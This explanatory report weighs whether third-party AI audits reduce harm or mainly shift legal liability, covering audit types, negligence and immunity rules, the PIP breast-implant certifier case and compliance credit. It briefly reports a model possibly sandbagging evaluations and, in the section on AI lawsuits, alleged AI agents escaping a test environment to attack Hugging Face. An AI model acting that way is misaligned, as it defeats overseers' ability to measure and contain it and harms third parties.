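# Do Third-Party AI Audits Reduce Harm or Mainly Shift Legal Blame?

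## What is a third-party AI audit, and what could it achieve?

A third-party AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated criteria, by a body that neither built the system nor uses it. Supporters expect audits to make AI safer, because an outsider may notice faults that a developer has missed or has reasons to overlook. Critics expect companies to buy a report, change little, and present the report in their defense when someone is harmed. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington, warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Both outcomes are possible, sometimes from the same audit.

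Until 2026, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) gave outsiders access when they chose to and largely on their own terms. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and Virginia took steps toward registering or licensing auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

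### Four activities that share a name

People use the word "audit" for very different work. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) classified this work by scope and independence. Scope runs from an open-ended search for problems to the measurement of a single number. Independence runs from a developer's own staff to outsiders who have no contract with the company. These complete outsiders often cannot see the technical details they would need. In a talk on the scheme, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen warned that vague language lets lawmakers and companies point to an "audit" that does not accomplish what they wanted.

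The narrowest kind of audit is a bias test of one product. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using automated hiring tools without one. The employer or the software vendor hires the auditor, who works from data on applicants' sex, race or ethnicity, and how the tool scored or selected them. The auditor uses these data to calculate ratios between groups. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer then publishes a summary. The auditor does not have to examine the model itself or check whether it picks good workers. Bogen rates this kind of test highly for comparing organizations and poorly for discovering new forms of discrimination.

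A model evaluation tests what a general model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive its users. The developer normally invites the evaluator, which may be a government institute or a nonprofit such as METR, and decides how much to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had only "black-box" access, which let them send the model prompts and read its answers but not look inside it. This limits what they can conclude. METR cautioned that the setup of its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing (cited in Future of Life Institute, 2026).

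Some evaluators get deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR published the result with a statement about redactions. More often, the public gets a passage in a system card, the document a developer releases with a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards did not name the evaluator. An evaluation may also have no pass mark. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work with AI companies consisted of informal pilots rather than formal audits.

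In a compliance audit, the auditor checks a company's conduct against a law or the company's own published safety policy. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, if need be on the developer's premises and with limits on note-taking. The auditor then signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", and the public gets a summary and a redacted copy. Because the Act's central duty is to write a safety framework and follow it, the auditor measures the company partly against a document the company wrote, and the company can make compliance easier by keeping that document vague.

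Finally, an audit can certify a company's management system, usually against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. The company hires a certification body, whose auditors read policies, risk assessments and internal records and interview staff to check whether the company has procedures for managing AI risk and follows them. A company that passes receives a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks. The process does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous behavior. A company could in principle hold the certificate and sell a harmful product, provided it followed its procedures when it decided to sell.

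Brundage and colleagues want more ambitious audits, which would combine tests of models with scrutiny of the whole company and require deep access to confidential information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while an auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels, and "frontier AI auditing" as they define it did not exist when they wrote.

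### How an audit could prevent harm

An audit reduces harm most directly when the auditor finds a fault and the developer fixes it. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. But an audit can fail in this because the auditor isn't in a position to see the fault or because nobody acts on it. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an early paper from Apollo Research, which does this work, reasonably argues that auditors reduce risk even if they catch only some flaws. It adds that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them. Bogen has seen developers carry on after assessors identified a problem, and recommends settling the consequences of a bad finding before the assessment begins.

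Deterrence works before the auditor arrives. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves a company an amount *s*, an auditor would notice the omission with probability *p*, and being caught would cost the company *c* in fines, lost sales or delay. A company that cares only about money skips the safeguard whenever *s* is greater than *p* × *c*. Better access for auditors raises *p*, but this does little good if *c* is close to zero, as it may be when the pledge is voluntary and the report confidential. Apollo itself claims only that the mere existence of auditors may increase safety "slightly".

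Audits can also inform buyers, insurers and regulators. A hospital choosing between two AI systems can hardly tell which developer was more careful, and the careless developer can make the same promises for less money. Care then earns nothing extra, so the market favors developers who skimp, a problem economists call adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let buyers reward careful developers and would give insurers, some of whom now exclude AI harms altogether, data for pricing policies. These benefits depend on readers understanding what the auditor checked. A hospital that mistakes a management-system certificate for proof that a product is safe may use the product where it would otherwise have hesitated, in which case the audit has increased the danger.

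Audits could also reduce harm through the records they require. A company that expects an audit has to write down who decided what and on what evidence. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) say in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard such records as optional and a waste of time. The prospect of an audit may already be changing that. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that developers formally appoint a senior safety officer and document how staff escalate serious incidents, well before the first audits in Illinois. Having to name a responsible person and write down reasons could well improve decisions, but it could also make people guarded. An engineer who expects an outsider to read a memo may leave out their most serious doubts. *Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce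 Department, raises the possibility that pressure to open up to outsiders works against rigorous self-examination.

### Harm and blame can move separately

An audit shifts blame when it changes who is liable for an injury or how much they pay. A court might accept the auditor's report as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, or a legislature might give audited companies a legal defense. Brundage and colleagues list possible "evidentiary support in court" among the benefits to developers, along with catching problems before they become costly. One audit may well provide both benefits, but it could also provide only one, as a hypothetical case shows.

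An audit can both reduce harm and shift blame. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's chatbot for questions about medicines sometimes recommends adult doses for children, and the company fixes the problem. A year later, an unrelated error injures a patient, and the company pays less than it otherwise would have because it shows the court its audit report. If the court had given the audit no weight, the company would have paid in full for the later error, but children would still have been safer by the same amount.

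Suppose instead that the auditor reviews the company's risk procedures and issues a certificate without ever testing the chatbot. Children keep getting the wrong doses. When their parents sue, the certificate helps the company argue that it was careful. Critics of audits fear this outcome, in which blame shifts but harm does not fall.

An audit may also neither reduce harm nor shift blame. If the auditor only measures whether the chatbot is equally polite to men and women, the company may publish the score, leave the doses unchanged and get no help from the audit in court. New York's hiring law may be a real example. The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behavior much, and the law left applicants free to sue for discrimination as before.

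An audit can also increase a company's liability or weaken its reasons to prevent harm. If an auditor reports a fault and the company ignores it, an injured person's lawyer can use the report against the company, which may end up paying more than if it had never hired an auditor. If an audit instead gives the company legal protection, the company expects to pay less for injuries and has less reason to prevent them, unless the protection requires steps that prevent them. So shifting blame does not by itself make an audit bad. Much depends on whether the work that satisfies the auditor also protects patients.

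### What would count as evidence

Much of what companies and governments report about audits is activity, such as contracts signed, tests run and reports published. The six companies in the White House agreement will only be adding to that activity when they hire their auditors. Changed conduct is better evidence of an audit's effect. A developer might fix a product, delay a release or withdraw a feature, but this counts only if it would not have happened without the audit, since the developer's own staff might have found the same fault a week later. The best evidence would show that fewer people were hurt. Good test scores do not show this. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that fixed benchmarks and short-term testing show little about how systems perform in the real world or whom they affect.

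Outcomes can be measured for hiring software, where rejected applicants number in the thousands. They are much harder to observe for the disasters people fear from frontier models. The Illinois law concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If the chance of such an incident were 2% a year, then even if audits halved it, the probability of ten years without one would be about 90% with audits and 82% without them. A decade without an incident would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether audits work. For frontier AI, changes in companies' conduct will probably be the best evidence available for a long time.

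Comparing audited companies with unaudited ones can mislead, even with plenty of data. Brundage and colleagues describe participation in outside assessment as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Those few may well have been more careful to begin with, which would create a selection problem. Suppose five careful developers have two serious incidents a year each, and five careless ones have six each. If only the careful five hire auditors, audited companies will have a third as many incidents as the rest, even if the auditors change nothing. The comparison can also make audited companies look worse, because auditors find incidents that an unaudited company would never have recorded.

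Researchers can avoid selection bias by studying companies that did not choose whether to be audited. They can assign audits at random, or track companies before and after a law requires audits and compare them with similar companies the law does not cover. The Illinois law looks useful for this comparison because it covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Unfortunately, only a handful of companies are near those thresholds, and the audit requirement does not begin until January 2028.

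## How does an audit change who is held responsible for harm?

When a product hurts someone in the United States, the injured person often sues for negligence. They have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by being less careful than a reasonable company, that the breach caused the injury, and that they suffered damage that the law compensates. An audit report can help either side on each of these points. Some people sue under strict product liability instead, where the issue is whether the product was defective. An audit usually counts for less there, because a careful company can still sell a defective product.

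### An audit report in a negligence case

Suppose a hospital uses the chatbot that recommends adult doses for children, and the parents of an injured child sue the chatbot's developer. The developer may first argue that it owed no duty to a child who never used its product. Courts decide this partly based on whether the harm was foreseeable, so an audit report that lists dosing errors as a risk weakens the developer's argument.

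The parties will mostly argue about breach. Under the best-known test, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The parents will argue that checking every dose against a children's table would have cost almost nothing. The developer will point to its audit and reply that it hired competent outsiders, took their advice and had no reason to suspect a fault.

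How much an audit helps a developer defend against a negligence claim depends on what the auditor examined. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box testing as the minimum for a meaningful audit. But they concede that it cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed best practice, and negligence depends on what the developer did. A management-system certificate covers the developer's practices, but the auditor may never have tested the system's output, such as a medical chatbot's answers about doses.

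The parents may want the report more than the developer does. If the auditor flagged wrong doses in March and the developer had changed nothing by November, the parents no longer have to argue that a reasonable company would have looked for the fault. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an auditor who traces an insurer's unfair prices to out-of-date accident data, writes a plan to correct them and monitors compliance in later audits. Those audits are good evidence of care if the insurer follows the plan, and a dated record of neglect if it doesn't. Florida is already relying on warnings in this way, though they need not come from an audit. Its June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes a negligence claim, according to PPC Land (2026), and the state's Attorney General accuses the company of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings".

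The rules of evidence also favor the parents a little. American courts generally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. A developer using a report to prove its chatbot was safe may therefore have to call the auditor as a witness, and the parents' lawyers can then cross-examine the auditor. Parents avoid this problem if they use the report only to prove that the developer had a warning, since the warning matters whether or not it was correct.

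On causation, a report that recommended a specific fix helps the parents if the fix would have corrected the dose. A report helps the developer if it shows that the audited version gave the right dose, and if the hospital later changed the settings. The audit doesn't change the cost of the child's injury, but courts can add punitive damages when a company consciously disregarded a danger. If management read an audit finding and ignored it, that is about the best proof of conscious disregard a plaintiff could have.

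### Who gets to read the report

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. The parents could ask for the final audit report, earlier drafts, emails with the auditor and any notes on why the developer rejected a recommendation.

Some documents are exempt from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers what a company and its lawyers tell each other in confidence to seek or give legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer who knew about the wrong doses would still have to testify about them.

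An ordinary audit probably fits neither exemption. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to write a report, and the bank claimed work-product protection for it. A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report, because Mandiant already worked for the bank and would have written much the same thing without a lawsuit. If a statute requires a developer to commission an audit every year, the developer would have an even weaker claim to secrecy.

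A developer might get around this by having its lawyers commission a private review before it invites a second auditor to write a public report. Users are safer if the developer fixes the faults the first review finds, but if it steers the second auditor away from them, legal privilege may conceal the evidence that it knew about them. However, a company that relies on a privileged report in its defense generally gives up the privilege.

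### From evidence to immunity

Under the usual American rule, a company that obeyed every relevant safety regulation can still be negligent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US injury law that judges often follow, treats compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may find that evidence insufficient. A regulation may set only a minimum, or its drafters may not have foreseen the situation. Courts treat industry custom similarly. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios, and the court held their owner liable even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A developer that passes an audit against an industry standard or its own policy could likewise still be found negligent.

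Failing an audit can affect liability more than passing one. In most states, a company that breaks a safety statute without an excuse automatically breaches its duty of care. An auditor's finding of a violation could therefore do much to prove the parents' case, while a finding of compliance is just one piece of evidence for the jury to weigh.

Legislatures can give an audit more weight than this. The mildest way is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the injured person disproves it. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a risk if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for that risk. The injured person can still win by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. Cen and Alur compare a legal presumption to the null hypothesis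 in a statistical test, the claim that stands until the evidence overturns it. On this view, presumptions matter most when evidence is scarce. Parents who can't see how a developer trained and tested its model may lose because they lack the evidence to overcome the presumption.

To use an affirmative defense, the developer has to prove that it qualifies, perhaps by producing a valid certificate. It can then defeat or reduce the claim even if the parents have convincing proof that it was careless. Since 2018 Ohio has offered such a defense in data-breach suits to companies whose cybersecurity programs follow a recognized standard.

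Immunity gives a company even stronger protection because it bars the claim outright, often before discovery, so the public may never learn what the company knew. From the mid-1990s, Michigan gave drugmakers nearly complete immunity for medicines that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved, unless the company had withheld information or bribed an official. Lawmakers repealed this immunity in 2023.

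The names of these protections only roughly indicate their strength. A "presumption" that an injured person can rebut only by proving fraud is close to immunity, and an "immunity" may protect a company very little if it lapses whenever the company departs from its safety plan. These protections all affect what injured people can recover, unlike lighter criminal penalties for companies with compliance programs.

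### When passing is cheaper than being careful

A shield can change a developer's behavior. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and cuts the expected harm from a product from $10 million to $2.5 million. A developer that must pay for all the harm will take the precaution, because its total expected cost falls from $10 million to $6.5 million.

Now suppose the law requires a $1 million audit and gives complete immunity to any developer that passes. Careful developers pass 95% of the time and careless ones with probability *p*. The expected costs are:

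- Care: $4m + $1m + 0.05 × $2.5m = $5.125m
- Neglect: $1m + $10m × (1 − *p*)

Neglect is cheaper for a developer once *p*, the share of careless developers who pass the audit, exceeds about 0.59. If nine in ten pass, the developer's cost of neglect falls to $2 million, while expected harm stays at $10 million. Injured people bear $9 million of that harm. Counting the audit fee, society is $4.5 million worse off than without the audit.

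An audit that careless developers rarely pass has the opposite effect. Without an audit, taking care saves the developer $3.5 million. With one, it saves $5.875 million − $10 million × *p*, where *p* is the chance that a careless developer passes. This is more than $3.5 million when *p* is below about 0.24. So even complete immunity can strengthen the incentive to be careful if the auditor is good at telling careful developers from careless ones.

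Lawmakers can also make the shield partial. If passing the audit removes a share *s* of the developer's liability, neglect is cheaper when *p* is greater than 0.2375 + 0.35/*s*.

| Share of liability a pass removes | Cost of care | Cost of neglect if *p* = 0.9 | Neglect is cheaper when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.13m | $2.00m | 0.59 |
| 75% | $5.72m | $4.25m | 0.70 |
| 50% | $6.31m | $6.50m | 0.94 |
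| 25% | $6.91m | $8.75m | never |

If passing the audit removes less than about 46% of a developer's liability, taking care is cheaper than being careless, even when every careless developer passes. But few developers will volunteer for an audit that removes little liability. A careful developer would not choose to pay $1 million for the audit unless passing removed at least about 42% of its liability.

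The example assumes that the developer cares only about expected cost, knows its chances of passing, pays for all the harm when it has no shield, and learns nothing from the audit. It also assumes that a careful developer pays for the harm that remains despite its care. Under a negligence rule that courts applied without error, a careful developer would owe nothing for that harm, which would raise the threshold for complete immunity only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60.

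The assumption of full payment matters much more. Companies often pay for only part of the harm they do, because victims can't prove what injured them or because the company runs out of money. If injured people recovered only 40% of their losses, the developer would skip the precaution even without an audit, since neglect would cost it $4 million and care $5 million. Immunity would then remove a deterrent that was already failing, and a demanding audit might prevent more harm. The audit might also reveal a fault the developer didn't know about. If the developer fixes it, expected harm falls below $10 million even though the developer had planned to skip the precaution.

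### Contracts and insurance

Contracts can determine who finally pays a judgment against the developer. The hospital's contract may contain an indemnity, a promise by the developer to reimburse the hospital for claims over the chatbot. A large developer may instead get a small clinic to promise to reimburse it. Auditors often cap their liability to the client at roughly the audit fee and have the client cover claims by others. These contracts don't bind the injured child's parents, who signed nothing and can still sue whoever was negligent.

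A hospital's contract with an AI developer might require the developer to hold a current audit certificate. The hospital could then claim for breach if the certificate lapsed or if the developer had misled the auditor to get it. This may give the developer a stronger reason to be honest than the remote prospect of a lawsuit by a patient. But an indemnity in the contract only covers losses up to what the party providing it can pay.

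Insurance spreads the cost of harm further. Like a legal shield, full cover at a flat premium gives a developer less reason to take care. An insurer can restore some of that incentive by charging more to developers with bad audits, but this depends on truthful reports. If a developer lied to its auditor and used the report to apply for cover, the insurer may try to cancel the policy after an accident, when injured people need the money.

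### When injured people sue the auditor

Indemnities and insurance were both inadequate in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled breast implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel from late 2002. To sell implants in Europe, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a certifier that a government has designated to assess medical devices, and it chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month.

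PIP's insurer, Allianz, tried to void PIP's policy because the company had made false statements. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French court ordered Allianz to compensate 29 women but capped its total payout at €3 million. The Law Gazette reports that up to 400,000 women may have received the implants, so the cap works out to €7.50 per woman. Thousands of women sued TÜV instead.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from the certifier TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. German courts cleared TÜV at first instance and on appeal, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court what the rules on medical devices required of a certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products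 GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but must take all the steps necessary to do its job once there is evidence that a device may break the rules. The court agreed that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages from a certifier.

French courts took a decade to settle whether TÜV was at fault. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered it to pay €53 million to six distributors and 1,600 women, but an appeal court later overturned the order, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. France's highest civil court set aside the appeal ruling in 2018. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable, in a separate group of claims. The Paris appeal court also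 held it liable that May.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV was at fault. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer system but left the entries for the approved gel accurate. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department. TÜV objected that professional standards required only sampling, and that matching gel to implants would have been complicated and made sense only if it already suspected something. The judges held that the mismatch was itself a warning sign and justified a surprise visit. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed them.

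TÜV did win on damages. The appeal court had made it pay for implants from April 2001 onward, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of compensation to another appeal court, in Lyon. Its reasoning implies that an auditor is liable only for harm that a competent audit would have prevented, which could leave women with earlier implants without a claim against TÜV.

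The rulings may also give auditors a reason to accept less access. The case against TÜV was strong partly because its auditors had reviewed the records that contained the mismatch. An auditor who agrees to less access may see fewer warning signs and so face less legal risk. In AI, the developer often decides how much the auditor sees. However, a court could find that accepting such limited access was negligent.

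American courts have been more open to claims against auditors and other certifiers over physical injury than over purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence over a client's accounts, fearing that the firm would otherwise owe money to anyone who relied on them. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, on the allegation that the magazine had given the shoes its seal without proper testing. An AI auditor that lets a developer advertise its certificate to patients could face a similar claim.

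### How AI companies have used audits so far

AI companies have cited audits in public, but no court has yet credited one in the lawsuits against Workday and OpenAI, the two that come closest to testing whether an audit changes who is held responsible.

HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews, was an early example of a company using an audit for publicity. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. In January 2021 HireVue announced that an outside auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. It also announced that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces. The audit covered only a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants and did not examine the facial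 analysis, which critics objected to most. No judge had asked HireVue to prove anything with the report, and the company was using it to defend its reputation and sales.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday, which makes personnel software, alleging discrimination by age, race, sex and disability. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026). The court has allowed the applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers, but only over what Workday's own AI does and not over criteria that an employer chose, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*.

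More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request for a wider class action, with a hearing due in March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments, and none of those it includes is based on an audit. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", which shifts responsibility to its customers without needing an audit. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people in the group. Some audits would not have helped anyway, because they leave out age, as New York City's bias audits do. Workday points out that the applicants' expert did not analyze age either, because the data contained no ages.

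California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over an attack in July in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence, but much of its argument would suit a negligence claim. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

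California's case against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own documents. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. When a developer publishes a policy and a list of incidents, auditors can check them and plaintiffs can compare them with the developer's conduct.

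OpenAI has so far cited outside assessments only in a press statement. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, listed "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps it has taken since the attack, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Reports written after an attack can show that a company responded well, but they are poor evidence that it was careful beforehand. They may even help the state, whose complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents were on a shared message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR had published the same two figures in August after an independent investigation.

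## Does legal credit for compliance programs reduce wrongdoing?

Courts have said so little about AI audits that the best evidence on legal credit comes from corporate compliance programs, which are the rules, training, hotlines and internal checks a company uses to stop its employees from breaking the law. For 35 years, American law has treated companies that had these programs more leniently, a practice known as compliance credit. A company runs its own program instead of hiring an outsider, but the arrangement is similar in that the company takes precautions that lawmakers approve of and is penalized less if they fail.

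### What a program is worth at sentencing

Federal guidelines for sentencing organizations took effect in November 1991. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the US Sentencing Commission's thirty-year review, reports that in the years before, witnesses had told the Commission that internal controls deter corporate crime. The Commission hoped companies would see the prospect of a lower fine as "a powerful financial reason" to set up effective programs.

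A judge who applies the guidelines first sets a base fine, normally the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table, the company's gain from the offense, and any loss it caused knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score. It starts at 5 points and rises if, for example, managers took part or the company obstructed justice. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), an effective compliance program takes off 3 points, and a company that promptly reports its own offense, cooperates and accepts responsibility loses another 5. Each score has two multipliers, which give the bottom and top of the range for the fine. For a company with a base fine of $10 million and a score of 7, the credits work out as follows:

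| Credit the company earns | Score | Multipliers | Range for the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1.4 to 2.8 | $14m–28m |
| Effective program | 4 | 0.8 to 1.6 | $8m–16m |
| Self-reporting | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4m–8m |
| Both | −1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5m–2m |

The program alone cuts the fine by about 43%. That cut is now larger in dollars because the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) raised the base fines in its table. An offense that carried a $10 million base fine now carries $15 million if the company committed it on or after November 1, 2026, so the same 3 points reduce the fine by between $9 million and $18 million.

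Judges almost never grant the credit. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and 11 of them received it. The fine guidelines applied to only about half of these organizations, partly because those guidelines don't cover environmental crimes, but even within that half only about 0.5% received credit. Nearly 90% of the organizations had no compliance program, so they could not earn credit for one. Of the 398 that had one, at most 3% received credit.

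The rules make the credit hard to get. If a company scored 7 because it has 50 or more employees and a manager with substantial authority joined in the offense, the manager's involvement also creates a presumption that the program was ineffective, which the company must rebut. If a top executive took part, the company normally gets no credit unless its own program caught the offense first, it promptly told the authorities, and its compliance staff were uninvolved and could report directly to the board.

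Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking a compliance program may contribute to a company's prosecution. Their figures can't show whether it does, because they cover only convicted organizations. About 70% of these had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms are less likely to have a formal program whether or not they break the law. In fiscal year 2021, 58% of the organizations sentenced had a program. That was the only year in which more than half did, and the reason may just be that programs have become common.

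### What prosecutors can offer

A company can gain far more from a prosecutor's leniency than from a judge's. A convicted company may lose customers and government contracts. A prosecutor can prevent this by declining to charge the company, or by deferring the case and dropping it if the company keeps certain promises for a few years. In 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, announced that prosecutors would consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. Companies that avoid conviction this way never appear in the Commission's statistics, so the 11 cases greatly understate how often programs have helped. Outsiders can seldom tell how much the program mattered, because prosecutors weigh it together with cooperation and other factors.

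Since 2017 the Justice Department has published guidance on judging these programs. Prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", and whether it works in practice. The September 2024 version, which the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance says remains in use, includes questions about how a company manages the risks of its own AI. A company can use documents to show that its program is well designed. To show that the program works, it needs evidence such as past investigations, managers it has disciplined and problems its own staff found. But prosecutors usually ask these questions after an offense, when the program has already failed at least once, and much of what they know comes from the company's lawyers.

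The Department of Justice now puts more weight on whether companies report their own misconduct. Under a single policy it adopted on March 10, 2026, for all its corporate criminal cases, companies that do so may avoid charges or pay much less, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The approach began in the unit that prosecutes foreign bribery and spread to the whole Criminal Division in 2018, according to the Department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page. Prosecutors still expect a company to find the root cause of the misconduct, discipline those responsible and run an effective compliance program, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

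The Department will no longer require a monitor for companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully. A monitor is an outsider, often a lawyer, who spends months or years checking whether a company has carried out its promised reforms. Monitoring was the closest equivalent in criminal enforcement to a third-party audit. Without it, prosecutors will have less independent evidence that a company is carrying out its new program.

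### Why a fake program can pay better than a real one

The best argument for compliance credit is that companies that look for wrongdoing create evidence against themselves, and without some credit the law may punish them for looking. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) defended reduced penalties partly on this ground in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*.

Take the company with the $10 million base fine, and suppose that without a program it has a 20% chance of committing an offense and the government has a 20% chance of finding out. A real program halves the chance of an offense. But it also triples the chance that the government finds out, because the company's own staff now discover offenses and write them down. A cosmetic program changes neither. If judges set fines in the middle of each range and can't tell the two kinds of program apart, the company can expect to pay:

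| Program | Chance of offense | Chance government learns of it | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | $21m | $840,000 |
| Real, no credit | 10% | 60% | $21m | $1,260,000 |
| Real, program credit | 10% | 60% | $12m | $720,000 |
| Cosmetic, program credit | 20% | 20% | $12m | $480,000 |
| Real, program credit and self-reporting | 10% | 60% | $1.25m | $75,000 |

With no credit, a real program raises the company's expected fine by half, even though it prevents half the offenses. Program credit fixes this, but only just. The real program saves the company $120,000, and the cosmetic one saves it $360,000 and is probably cheaper to run. Credit for self-reporting reverses the order, because a company with a cosmetic program never finds anything to report. (The last row assumes that the company reports every offense the government would otherwise learn of.)

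*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) makes the classic argument that legal credit encourages cosmetic programs. Companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, and courts struggle to judge how well it worked, especially after a violation. So a company that profits from breaking the law can use a cosmetic program for legal protection and keep breaking it. Krawiec argues that credit also burdens honest companies, which must keep adding procedures for fear of looking worse than their competitors when something goes wrong. She faults legislators and courts for making so much depend on programs without checking whether they worked, though she does not think most managers are insincere.

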